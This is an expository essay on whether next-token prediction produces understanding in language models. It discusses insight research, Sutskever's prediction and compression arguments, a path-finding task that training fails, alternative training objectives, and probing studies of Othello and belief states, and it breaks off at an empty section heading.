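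Janet Metcalfe asked people to rate their "warmth" at intervals while they worked on a problem, meaning how close they felt to the solution, as in the children's game. On routine problems such as algebra the ratings rose gradually, but on insight problems they stayed low until shortly before the answer. *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* found that ratings also rose more abruptly for riddles people solved with an "Aha!" experience than for riddles they solved without one.

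But these ratings measure a feeling, and the restructuring behind it may be slower. *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving* describes the evidence for sudden restructuring as inconclusive, and cites the suggestion that the suddenness is an illusion that arises because people can't observe their own thinking. According to *Real World Problem-Solving*, an "Aha!" moment is neither necessary nor sufficient for insight, and researchers still disagree about whether insight is more than an ordinary search through many possibilities.

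### Which parts carry over to a machine

Of the features of insight, restructuring applies best to machine learning systems, because it concerns how a solver represents a problem, not how solving it feels. A researcher would want to show that a model first represented the Roman numeral X as the number ten, then as two sticks, and that this change led to the solution. Impasse also applies, as a series of failed attempts that share an assumption.

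Researchers can't check whether a model has a feeling of warmth, but they have a reasonable substitute. They can stop a reasoning trace at regular intervals, make the model answer immediately, repeat this many times and record how often it is right. If the share of correct answers stays near zero and then jumps, the progress itself was sudden, which Metcalfe couldn't establish about people from their ratings. The word "wait" is much weaker evidence. A model may have learned it from text in which people change their minds, and the word and a change of approach can each occur without the other.

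Sudden change during training, as in the case of grokking described earlier, is different from sudden change within one reasoning trace. Training alters the model's settings, so researchers can see the change by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Within one reasoning trace, the settings stay fixed. Only the text so far and the activations computed from it change, so the comparison has to be between earlier and later points in the trace.

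Human insight usually involves both kinds of change. Someone who solves the matchstick puzzle today will probably solve it faster next week, whereas a model begins its next conversation with the same settings unless its developers train it on what it wrote. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) include both changes in their formal definition of an "Aha!" moment. Earlier checkpoints must have failed on the problem, and a change of strategy within the trace must help the current checkpoint.

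A jump in scores between checkpoints doesn't establish restructuring either. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a problem right. If its reliability on each step improves from 80% to 95%, its chance of solving the problem goes from about 11% to about 60%. Steady improvement at the same method can therefore look like a breakthrough when the test records only final answers.

### Four meanings of "several perspectives"

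Insight replaces one way of seeing a problem with another. People also say models have several perspectives at once, which can mean at least four different things. Suppose a model reads a story in which a pupil adds the first four odd numbers but forgets the 1 and gets 15, while the narrator gives the correct total of 16.

Tracking the pupil's mistaken belief would help the model predict her next line. To do this, the model would need a viewpoint representation, which is an internal record of who is speaking or what that person believes. There would be good evidence for one if a probe could read both the pupil's belief and the narrator's, and if steering could change what the pupil says next without changing the narrator's lines. A model could have such a representation even if it had only one method for adding odd numbers and wrote no reasoning trace.

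A model can represent one problem in several ways without writing a dialogue between different speakers in its reasoning trace. For example, it might represent a sum both as a formula and as a shape, and use whichever suits the question. Researchers could test for this with questions that require moving from one representation to the other, and by changing each representation inside the model to see whether the relevant answers change. The model might never mention the two representations in its trace, and it might give the same answer every time.

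Internal debate, by contrast, is a property of the trace. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) look for four kinds of passage: questions followed by answers, shifts to another viewpoint, conflicts between viewpoints, and reconciliations. They use a second language model to label the traces, and its labels agree fairly well with a human rater's (an average of 0.756, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one of their examples, the trace from a sentence-rewriting task includes the word "deep-seated" as a candidate, followed by an objection that it would add an idea the original didn't contain.

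Such labels can show that a trace has the form of a debate, but not that the debate affected the answer. A researcher could test for an effect by deleting the objection and letting the model continue from that point. Both sides of a debate may also rely on the same representation. For example, two voices that disagree about whether to include the 1 can rely on the same addition. Neither voice has to correspond to a real person whose beliefs the model is tracking.

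To measure answer diversity, one has to ask the model the same question many times under the same settings and count the different answers or methods, ignoring differences in wording. A model can give diverse answers without having a good method, for example by guessing 15, 16 and 20. A model that could give two proofs may also give the same one every time. Internal debate doesn't guarantee diversity either, since the same side could win in every trace.

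### Two ways to add odd numbers

The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, which is 4².

The algebraic proof starts from the fact that the kth odd number is 2k − 1. Adding up 2k − 1 for every k from 1 to n gives twice the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, minus n. The sum of those whole numbers is n(n + 1)/2, so the total is n(n + 1) − n, which is n².

The other proof builds a square out of L-shaped layers. In this diagram, each digit marks the layer that a cell belongs to:

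```
4 4 4 4
3 3 3 4
2 2 3 4
1 2 3 4
```

The first layer is a single cell, and the next three have 3, 5 and 7 cells. Layer k has two arms of k cells each that share a corner, so it contains k + k − 1 cells, which is the kth odd number. The first n layers form n rows of n cells.

The "−1" in the algebra is therefore the shared corner in the picture. A solver who sees this can use one proof to correct the other. Suppose she misremembers the kth odd number as 2k + 1. Her algebra then gives n² + 2n, or 24 when n is 4. The picture shows that something is wrong, because the layers always make a square and 24 isn't a square number. It also shows where the mistake is, since she added a corner instead of subtracting one.

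Having both proofs also makes it easier to find new results. Someone looking at the square might wonder what happens if they wrap layers around a cube instead. Algebra gives the size of the kth layer as k³ − (k − 1)³, so the first four layers contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 small cubes, and the running totals are 1, 8, 27 and 64. The same subtraction works for fourth powers, which can't be drawn, so a solver with only the picture would have had to stop at the cube. Without the picture, a solver would have had less reason to start looking for these results.

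Both proofs are common in textbooks, so asking a model to write them out would reveal little. Asking which cell corresponds to the "−1" would reveal more, as would giving the model a flawed derivation and seeing whether it can use the picture to find the error.

### Is one good explanation enough?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that understanding requires more than one representation. He wrote in *Music, Mind, and Meaning* (1981) that "if we understood something just one way, we would not understand it at all". He later put this more mildly in *Commonsense-Based Interfaces* (Minsky, 2000), where someone with only one way of understanding a thing "scarcely" understands it, because she has no other way to try when that one fails.

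Minsky (2005) illustrates this in *The Emotion Machine* with the many ways people judge distance. They use an object's apparent size, what it overlaps, how hazy it looks, the difference between the images in their two eyes, and their memory of where they left it. Each method has a weakness. For instance, focusing the eye works only for nearby things, and some people cannot compare the images from their two eyes. Yet people rarely walk into doors, because they can switch between methods. Minsky proposes that the brain makes switching fast by linking the corresponding parts of different representations, much as the corner cell corresponds to the "−1".

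He doubted that neural networks could do this, because they reduce every relationship to a number, and the rest of the system cannot trace a number back to its source. Researchers have since found readable features inside large networks, which weakens his objection, although the networks themselves may not be able to reason about those features.

The obvious counterexample to Minsky's claim is a person who has one good explanation and grasps it fully. A pupil might know only the picture of the layered square, yet be able to say why each layer has an odd number of cells. To sum the sixth to the tenth odd numbers, she takes a 5-by-5 square out of a 10-by-10 one and gets 75. For even numbers, she starts with two cells side by side and finds that the layers make a rectangle, n cells by n + 1. She will get stuck on fourth powers, but it would be strange to say she doesn't understand the sum of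 the odd numbers at all.

Minsky could reply that she already has two representations, because the proof counts the same cells first in layers and then in rows. This is true, but it makes his claim much less interesting, because most explanations connect two descriptions of the same thing, and almost anyone who had understood a single proof would meet the requirement. The milder version of his claim is easier to defend. A second representation extends what a solver can do, and so, on an ability-based account, it extends her understanding, but it doesn't follow that she had none before.

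The philosopher Elisabeth Camp makes a stronger argument for multiple perspectives, though it concerns large and complicated subjects. *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding* (Camp, 2019) defines a perspective as an open-ended disposition to notice certain features of things, explain them in certain ways and respond accordingly. The features someone notices need not be the ones she uses in explanations. For example, Barack Obama's ears might be prominent in a person's idea of him without explaining anything else about him.

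Camp argues that even if physics describes everything, people will need different perspectives to explain it, because patterns occur at very different scales and the sciences classify things differently. A virologist might sort the cases in an epidemic by strain and an economist by occupation. One database could hold both classifications, but Camp thinks merging sometimes fails, because what counts as a single feature in one classification may conflict with how another divides things. If she is right, nobody could fully understand a subject where merging fails from one perspective, even with all the facts.

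This doesn't rule out the pupil, whose subject is small enough for one classification to cover it. Camp herself imagines a single, complete explanation of everything, and asks what a person would need beyond accepting every statement in it. She answers that the explanation has to organise the person's thinking, so that the person can say why things are as they are and what would follow if they changed. The pupil with one picture can do this for odd numbers. Another pupil who had memorised both proofs but couldn't answer a question about either would understand less, despite having more representations.

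Camp's account is less helpful about internal debate, where rival positions interact in a trace. *What's in a perspective?*, a later paper, objects that Camp's account lacks the resources to analyse how perspectives interact.

The counterexample also assumes that the pupil's one explanation is good, which she may not be able to know. Camp warns that an intuitively satisfying way of seeing something can make people complacent and blind them to facts that don't fit, and she recommends trying conflicting perspectives as part of the remedy. Having several methods isn't enough, since Freeborn's fractured networks have many and still go wrong. Minsky thought a solver also needs to know when a method is failing and which one to try next. A test of whether a model has more than one useful representation should therefore include cases where one gives the wrong answer, and check whether the model uses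 another to correct it.

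## What next-token prediction rewards in theory

The best-known argument that predicting text requires understanding comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that a system trained to predict what people write could at best match people. Sutskever replied that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced the token. He argued that people's words come from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor would have to work out what those are like. He thought it could then extrapolate to someone with far more insight than anyone in the training data.

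The argument that next-token prediction leads to understanding has four steps. First, what people write depends on facts about them and about the world. Second, a predictor that has information about those facts can do better than one that doesn't, so the best predictor infers them from the text it has seen. Third, training produces something close to the best predictor. Fourth, inferring the facts behind a text amounts to understanding them.

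Few people would dispute that words depend on the world. Whether inferring the facts amounts to understanding depends on the account of understanding. The steps between these two points concern probabilities and training, and a small example shows how much they establish.

### Two authors

Suppose Anna and Ben each wrote half of a collection of unsigned documents, which consist of answers to yes-or-no questions. Anna answers "yes" 90% of the time and Ben 10% of the time, whatever the question. The loss here is measured in bits, using base-2 logarithms, so an answer with a predicted probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit.

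A predictor that does not use authorship can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit on every answer. A predictor that identifies the author as Anna gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.15 bits when she says "yes" and 3.32 bits when she says "no", so its average loss is 0.47 bits.

If a predictor's input doesn't name the author but includes one earlier answer from the same document, a "yes", Anna is nine times as likely as Ben to be the author. The probability that she wrote it is therefore 0.9. The probability of another "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the average loss is 0.68 bits.

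| What the predictor knows | Average loss on the next answer (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the author | 1.00 |
| One earlier answer | 0.68 |
| Two earlier answers | 0.59 |
| Three earlier answers | 0.53 |
| The author | 0.47 |

The predictor improves more slowly after the first answer, partly because the first two answers disagree 18% of the time, which returns it to its starting prediction. But every step down the table still rewards inferring who is writing.

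None of this involves deciding whether Anna or Ben is right. If the questions are about geography, a predictor that can name every capital city has the same loss as one that can name none, because neither author's answers depend on geography. Geographical facts do lower the loss if a teacher writes "right" or "wrong" after each answer. If half of the correct answers are "yes", a predictor that lacks these facts has a loss of 1 bit on each of the teacher's marks, and one that has them has a loss of zero.

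Knowledge of the facts also lowers loss when authors are reliably right or reliably wrong. Suppose Anna gives the correct answer 90% of the time and Ben gives the incorrect one 90% of the time. A predictor with access to the facts and the author's identity averages a loss of 0.47 bits per answer, compared with 1 bit without the facts. But to get that lower loss on Ben's documents, it has to predict his false answers as confidently as it predicts Anna's true ones.

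When two authors disagree, the next-token loss favours a viewpoint representation, here a record of which author is speaking and how that author answers. It rewards reconciling the two authors only if the text goes on to do so, as some court judgments, published corrections and online arguments do.

### Hidden sources and belief states

The calculation for Anna and Ben is a case of Bayesian inference about a hidden source. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the general formula, which in words is

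p(next token | text so far) = the sum, over all sources, of p(next token | text so far, source) × p(source | text so far)

The 0.82 above is this sum with two sources. A source can be a person, a style, a topic or a task.

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same idea to explain in-context learning, a pretrained model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They assumed each training document has a hidden concept behind it. As *Position* (2024) restates the set-up, the concept fixes the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and emits tokens. A prompt that lists three countries with their capitals is evidence for one concept over others, and a predictor that fits the training documents will continue the list with a capital. Real documents don't come from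 a process this simple, so the result shows how in-context learning could arise from pretraining, but not how closely actual models follow this account.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that the conclusion follows from few assumptions. If documents come from a mixture of sources, a predictor that minimises the loss must predict better as it reads more of a document, because the text reveals the source. They trained small networks on artificial data with known sources, and the loss at each position approached the value they had calculated. One of their data sets uses two biased coins and has the same structure as the Anna and Ben example. In another, half the sequences mention Mr. Dursley, from the Harry Potter books, and half mention Mr. Wonka. The trained network's prediction has low confidence the first time a name follows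 "Mr." and high confidence after that.

With a wide range of coins, not knowing which one is being flipped adds about 1/(2n) to the loss after n flips (in natural-logarithm units), so doubling the number of flips halves the extra loss. Inference can also make predictions temporarily worse. When Riechers and colleagues gave a fair coin to a network trained on many coins, its loss rose at first because the early flips happened to favour one side, which suggested a biased coin. These results concern text like the training data, and Riechers and colleagues leave open how far the same ability extends to unfamiliar sources.

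What such a predictor needs to remember is called a belief state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, define it as a summary b of the text so far that satisfies

E[f(future tokens) | b] = E[f(future tokens) | text so far]

for every function f of the future tokens (with a technical condition that f is bounded). In other words, someone who has the summary would gain nothing for prediction by going back to the text. For Anna and Ben a single number is enough, namely how many more times "yes" has occurred than "no". A document that begins "yes, no, yes" has the same belief state as one that begins "yes".

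A predictor must store more than the probabilities of the next token. If a third author, Carl, signs his documents and answers by flipping a coin, the probability of "yes" is 0.5 at the start of both his documents and unsigned ones. After a first "yes", it stays at 0.5 for Carl but rises to 0.82 in the unsigned document. A predictor that treated the two openings as the same would give the wrong probability for the second answer in at least one of them.

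A belief state can also leave out much that matters to people. Anna might say "yes" because she is polite or because she is an optimist. If the two motives always produce the same text, no predictor can tell them apart, and doing so would not lower the loss. Sutskever's argument therefore holds only for the parts of reality that affect later text.

A low loss also doesn't require the network to store a belief state in any particular place. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which can access every earlier token at each prediction and so can recalculate the necessary information. Finding out whether trained networks do contain belief states, or records of who is speaking, requires experiments on particular models.

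### The compression version

Later in 2023, Sutskever put the argument in terms of compression in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports that the talk's central idea was the link between good compressors and good predictors. If a model gives a token probability p, a computer can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. The model's total loss on a file is therefore close to the size of the file when compressed using the model.

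The transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* has him ask what a good compressor would do with two files, X and Y, joined together. It would use patterns in X to shorten Y, so that

size(X and Y together) ≤ size(X) + size(Y)

and the difference measures what the files have in common. Two answers from one of the unsigned documents cost 2 bits if they are compressed separately and 1.68 bits if they are compressed together. The 0.32 bits saved are due to the author they share. Sutskever offers this as the reason why learning to predict ordinary text helps with other tasks. Whatever the text has in common with the task, a good compressor will already have found.

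The ideal compressor in this theory would find the shortest program that outputs the data. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute in general. No other compression method can beat the ideal compressor by more than a fixed allowance for the length of a program that carries out the other method. Sutskever suggests that gradient descent approximates the search for the shortest program, because a neural network is a kind of small computer and training searches for a program it can run.

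That suggestion is the weakest part of the argument. The theorem is about the shortest program, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to get anywhere near it. The next-token loss also covers only half of Freeborn's test for real compression, since it measures how much of the data remains to be explained but not how long the explanation is. Still, memorising one document doesn't help predict others, so training favours general patterns when a model reads most of its text only once.

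Sutskever claims only that no other method could have got more help out of the data than the ideal compressor. If the data were random, there would be nothing to find. By November 2025 he was also less impressed by the results of training in practice, saying in a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is compatible with his earlier claim about a perfect predictor, but it makes that claim a less useful guide to real models.

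### How small the reward can be

A detective story of 1,000 tokens might have eight equally plausible suspects and a detective who finally names the murderer. A predictor that doesn't know who did it gives each name a probability of one eighth, so its loss on the murderer's name is 3 bits, while a predictor that has solved the case has no loss there. Both can copy the name after the detective has spoken, so solving the case saves 3 bits on one token in 1,000 and lowers the average loss by 0.003 bits per token.

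Random variation between training runs can easily hide differences of this size. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained the same model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, five times from different random starting points. The standard deviation of the loss was a little under 0.001 bits per byte of text, or 0.003 to 0.004 bits per token at roughly four bytes to a token. A model that had learned to solve every such mystery could therefore have the same loss as an ordinary model with a slightly lucky starting point.

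Training can still reward finding the solution when the average effect on loss is small. Gradient descent responds to individual errors, and the error on the murderer's name is large. One token in 1,000 also amounts to 15 billion tokens in a training set the size of Llama 3's. The same ability to follow clues may help with legal reports and medical case histories. As a model exhausts the easier ways to reduce its loss, hard tokens account for more of the loss that remains.

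However, a model can earn some of the same reward through shortcuts. If it learns that the murderer is hardly ever one of the four most suspicious characters, it rules out half the names and gains 1 of the 3 bits without understanding the plot. Grammar, by contrast, helps with nearly every token. So how much the loss rewards understanding something depends on how often that thing affects the next word and how much of the benefit a shortcut can capture.

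### What text alone can teach about meaning

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts tokens accurately will have similar internal vectors for tokens that occur in similar contexts. This supports the old idea in linguistics that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts.

The result has an error term, √(ε/p), where ε is the model's prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer of the two tokens. If ε is 0.0001, the error term is 0.32 when the rarer token appears once in every 1,000 tokens and more than 3 when it appears once in every 100,000. Wang measures the difference between contexts on a scale from 0 to 1, so the theorem gives no information in the second case. Words that appear in similar contexts also don't always have similar meanings. For example, "hot" and "cold" can both describe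 water, weather and a reception.

In 2021, William Merrill and colleagues studied what a system could instead learn from assertions, such as a line of code stating that two expressions are equal. They proved that if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a system can use assertions to build representations that preserve which expressions have the same meaning. It could learn that "2 + 3" and "5" are equivalent without ever encountering five objects. If an expression's value can change with context, as that of "x + 1" does, it can be impossible for any program to build such representations in general.

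Natural language is full of expressions like "x + 1", including "here", "my sister" and "the president". But an impossibility proof of this kind only rules out a method that always works, so a model could still be right in nearly all ordinary cases. Even in the favourable case, the system learns only which expressions share a meaning. On Bender and Koller's view, it would still lack what connects those expressions with the world.

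Still, relations within text can determine a surprising amount. Sutskever gives the example of simple ciphers in which each letter stands for another. With enough ordinary and enciphered English, one can work out the cipher by finding the substitution that makes the two look statistically alike, without seeing any message in both forms. He thinks the same might work for translation between languages. This method links one body of text to another, so it doesn't answer Bender and Koller, but it makes it harder to predict which practical abilities a system trained on text will lack.

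### A path-finding task that training fails

So far the arguments have been about the best possible predictor. The simple task on which training failed to find a good one, mentioned earlier, is a path-finding problem that Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan designed for *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. Several paths lead outward from a central point, and the model has to give the path to a particular goal. A small version might look like this:

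```
5 → 12 → 3 → 40
5 → 8 → 27 → 19
```

The model receives the six links in random order rather than the picture, followed by the start (5) and the goal (19), and should answer "5, 8, 27, 19". The easy method is to work backwards. The only link to 19 comes from 27, and the only link to 27 comes from 8.

During training, however, the model predicts each token with the correct answer up to that point in view.

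| Part of the answer already shown | Next token | Simplest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | Trace the path back from 19 |
| 5, 8 | 27 | Find the link that starts at 8 |
| 5, 8, 27 | 19 | Find the link that starts at 27 |

Only the first of these predictions requires planning. The model can make each of the others by looking up one link in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

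The cheat also makes the remaining token harder to learn. Once the model predicts 27 and 19 by looking up links, training on those tokens no longer helps it learn to trace a path backwards. It has to learn the whole backward procedure from the first step alone. A nearly correct procedure gives an answer as bad as a random one, so gradient descent has none of the small improvements it relies on. If there were ten candidate operations for each of four backward steps, only one of the 10,000 combinations would reduce the loss.

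Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks, including a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which isn't a transformer, on 200,000 examples of each layout. The networks learned to reproduce the training answers, but on new examples of the same layout they did no better than picking a path at random. With five paths, they were right about 20% of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not the goal was there, as expected if they had learned the cheat.

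Two changes to the training confirmed the diagnosis. When the answers ran from the goal back to the start, even networks trained from scratch learned the task. The researchers also replaced the visible part of the answer with a meaningless symbol, so the networks had to predict the whole path from the problem alone. The networks often failed to learn this, but they succeeded on some of the easier layouts, where they learned the tokens nearest the goal first.

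The failure happened despite a strong incentive. A blind guess among five paths adds 2.3 bits of loss, and a predictor that works backwards would avoid all of it. The failure is therefore a counterexample to the claim that training comes close to the best predictor whenever the incentive is strong enough. How often this happens with ordinary text is unknown. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that it affects stories, where the writer has to plan a backstory before introducing the conflict it will resolve, but they didn't test this. A model can also avoid the problem by writing the backward steps in a reasoning trace before it answers, if some stage of training has taught it to.

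### Predicting representations instead of tokens

Yann LeCun drew a more sweeping conclusion in 2022, that predicting tokens can't produce the structured representations that planning and reasoning require, according to a summary by Dubois, who disagrees with him, in *From Tokens to States* (2026). LeCun has also pointed out that small errors add up. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that accumulating errors are a problem in carrying out a plan, and that a system able to notice its errors could go back and correct them.

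LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the system turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a representation. Another part uses that representation and an action to predict the representation of the next observation. The loss compares the predicted representation with the actual one, so the system doesn't have to predict exact pixels.

Predicting representations instead of tokens is attractive because the system can ignore details nobody could predict. If an author is equally likely to write "sofa" or "couch", the choice adds 1 bit to a token predictor's loss, however well it understands the room being described. The choice would add nothing if the system predicted a representation that treated the two words as the same. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which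 predicting representations held up better than predicting observations when the observations were unpredictable or the planning was difficult.

But a system that can discard details may discard the wrong ones. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) describes the extreme case, a system that represents every text by the same list of numbers. It predicts its next representation perfectly, but its word predictions can be no better than guesses based on overall word frequencies. Developers add constraints to prevent this collapse.

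Conversely, Hong also proves that a model can predict the next token as well as possible while part of its internal state drifts without affecting its predictions. If the model then runs for several steps on its own internal states, without producing words, the error grows with every step. In one of Hong's examples, it is eight times as large after eight steps. A good score on one objective therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

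Dubois responds to LeCun by denying that there are two rival approaches. He first argues that a language model is already a limited world model, in which the state is the text so far and the only action is to add a token. This is true under his definitions, but it establishes little, because the "world" is a document, and adding a token to a document needs no understanding of anything else. The argument is open to Gupta and Pruthi's complaint about theories that can count anything as a world model.

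Dubois's better argument is that LeCun's objection concerns what a language model outputs, and a network that outputs tokens may still represent the state of the world internally. He then places the objectives on a continuum that runs from predicting one token to predicting several tokens, then a summary of the coming text, then the model's own next internal state, and finally to JEPA. Researchers have already built systems at each stage, and all but the last can learn from ordinary text. JEPA needs records of actions and their results. Dubois estimates that there are about a billion such samples, compared with some ten trillion tokens of text.

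The continuum makes it plausible that developers can move towards LeCun's goal gradually. It doesn't refute LeCun's claim that the goal is a different one, and Dubois agrees that current language models can't plan actions in the physical world. Hong's results also give reason not to assume that what a model learns at one point on the continuum will carry over to the next.

### Objectives that look further ahead

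Multi-token prediction is the smallest departure from the usual objective. At each position, the model predicts the next token and, through additional outputs, the few tokens after it. In the path-finding example, a model that has seen only "5" would have to predict 27 as well as 8. It can no longer find 27 by looking up the link that starts at 8, because it hasn't been shown the 8.

Czinczoll and colleagues compared ordinary next-token training with multi-token training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Ordinary training solved 46.4% of puzzles with new targets, and the best multi-token version solved 58.9%. But across a suite of 22 general tests, the three multi-token methods had lower average scores, between 35.8 and 39.9, compared with 40.4 for ordinary training.

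The paper's own method, LightMTP, trains the model to predict its internal states a few tokens ahead instead of the tokens themselves. Models trained this way solved up to 56.7% of the Countdown puzzles and scored about as well on the general tests as models trained the ordinary way. The models were small, and earlier research suggests that the drawbacks of multi-token prediction may shrink above about 3 billion parameters. The objectives also covered at most ten tokens ahead, which is a large part of a Countdown solution but very little of a detective story.

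Teoh and colleagues instead train a model to predict its next internal state from its current state and the next token, in order to make the state a belief state. In the two-author example, someone who remembers how many more times "yes" has occurred than "no" can update that count after each answer without rereading the document, which they couldn't do if they remembered only the latest answer. If a state is enough both to predict the next token and to calculate the next state, it must contain everything needed to predict the rest of the text.

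Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize the next-token loss on related grounds in *NITP*, because very different internal states can give the same probabilities. They found that the states of ordinarily trained models became more alike during training. To address this, they train the model's last layer to predict how one of its early layers will represent the next token. This raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, by 5.7 points. Since the target is still only one token away, the method does not directly reward planning.

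Reinforcement learning pretraining, or RLP, rewards reasoning more directly. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, have the model write a short thought before it predicts a token of ordinary text. The reward is

log p(actual next token | text so far, thought) − log p(actual next token | text so far)

with the second probability coming from a slightly older version of the model that doesn't see the thought. In the detective story, a thought that narrows eight suspects down to two raises the probability of the right name from one eighth to one half and earns 2 bits. No rater or answer key is needed, because the text itself supplies the answer.

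Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to a base model with 1.7 billion parameters and tested it on mathematics and science. Its average score rose from 30.3 to 36.0, while further ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9. Nearly all of the difference came from science, where the extra pretraining made the model worse. In mathematics, RLP led by one point. After both models went through the same fine-tuning, RLP's overall lead narrowed, with scores of 42.5 and 39.9.

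RLP explicitly rewards useful reasoning, but reasoning still counts as useful only if it helps predict the text. Suppose a model has no idea who wrote one of the unsigned documents, and then writes a thought that correctly identifies Anna as the author. The thought earns a reward of 0.53 bits on average, because knowing the author reduces the model's prediction loss from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. A thought that weighs Anna's view against Ben's and correctly decides who is right earns nothing unless something later in the document depends on the answer.

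## Probing for models of the subject matter

In theory, a predictor that keeps track of the facts behind a text can reach a lower loss than one that doesn't. Researchers can check whether training produces such a predictor most easily with small subjects, such as a board game or a street map, because they can write down every fact and compare it with what is inside the network.

### A board the network never saw

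In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, the trapped discs flip to her colour, and every legal move must flip at least one disc. The disc on a square can change colour many times, so determining its colour from the list of moves requires working through the game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. After training, the network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening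 moves, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. On an untrained network of the same design, the probes were wrong about 26% of the time, which is better than guessing because even random activations carry some information about the moves. On the trained network, the error rate was 1.7% at the best layer. But these probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which can only detect a direction in the activations, never had an error rate below 20%.

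Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The network always predicts the current player's move, so it matters whether a disc belongs to that player, not whether it is black. A black disc is the current player's on odd turns and the opponent's on even ones, so no single direction can represent "black" throughout a game. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, compared with 75% for the colour labels. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, because the researcher may have described it in the wrong terms.

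Both teams also tested whether the network used its record of the board. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output for one chosen square changed, then let the network continue. The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the altered board, so the researchers could count how many the network missed or wrongly included. The average was 0.12 mistakes per case, compared with 2.68 when they did not alter the activations. On altered boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 mistakes per case, by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

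These edits are strong evidence because they produced specific moves that the researchers could predict. A network that only matched move lists to similar lists in its training data would have no basis for choosing the right moves on an impossible board.

The same objective doesn't always produce such an accurate record of the board. Li and colleagues also trained a network on fewer than 150,000 championship games. It made illegal moves about 5% of the time, and the best probe for its board was wrong on more than 9% of squares. Still, the basic result holds for more than one architecture. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned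 similar features.

### The shape of uncertainty

Unlike a list of Othello moves, which determines the board, most text leaves the facts behind it uncertain. A predictor then needs a belief state, which is a probability for each possible state of the hidden source. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in networks trained on artificial sources.

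For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a source with three hidden states. A belief about the source's current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners and complete ignorance in the middle. The correct beliefs after every possible sequence of outputs form a fractal, a pattern with structure at ever smaller scales. The researchers calculated this pattern from the source alone. They then trained a transformer on the source's output and looked for a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the three probabilities. The mapped points closely reproduced the fractal.

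A fitting procedure with 64 numbers to work with might find almost any shape. To rule this out, Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong sequence, and the fitted points collapsed to the middle of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the sequences also worked on the other 80%. The pattern emerged gradually during training and was more accurate when the network's loss was lower.

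Another source produces two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states and, as in the earlier example of Carl's signed documents, many of them give the same probabilities for what comes next. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but differences in next-digit probabilities poorly (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that did not affect its next prediction but would matter later. These distinctions were spread over several layers and partly lost by the last one, so probing only the last layer would have missed some of them.

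The fractal is impressive because the researchers predicted it before they looked, but they could do so only because they had built the data source and knew its hidden states. Nobody can list the hidden states behind English text. The linear fit also shows only that the beliefs can be recovered from the activations. The experiment did not include an edit to the activations like the one that made the Othello result convincing.

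### Addition on a clock face

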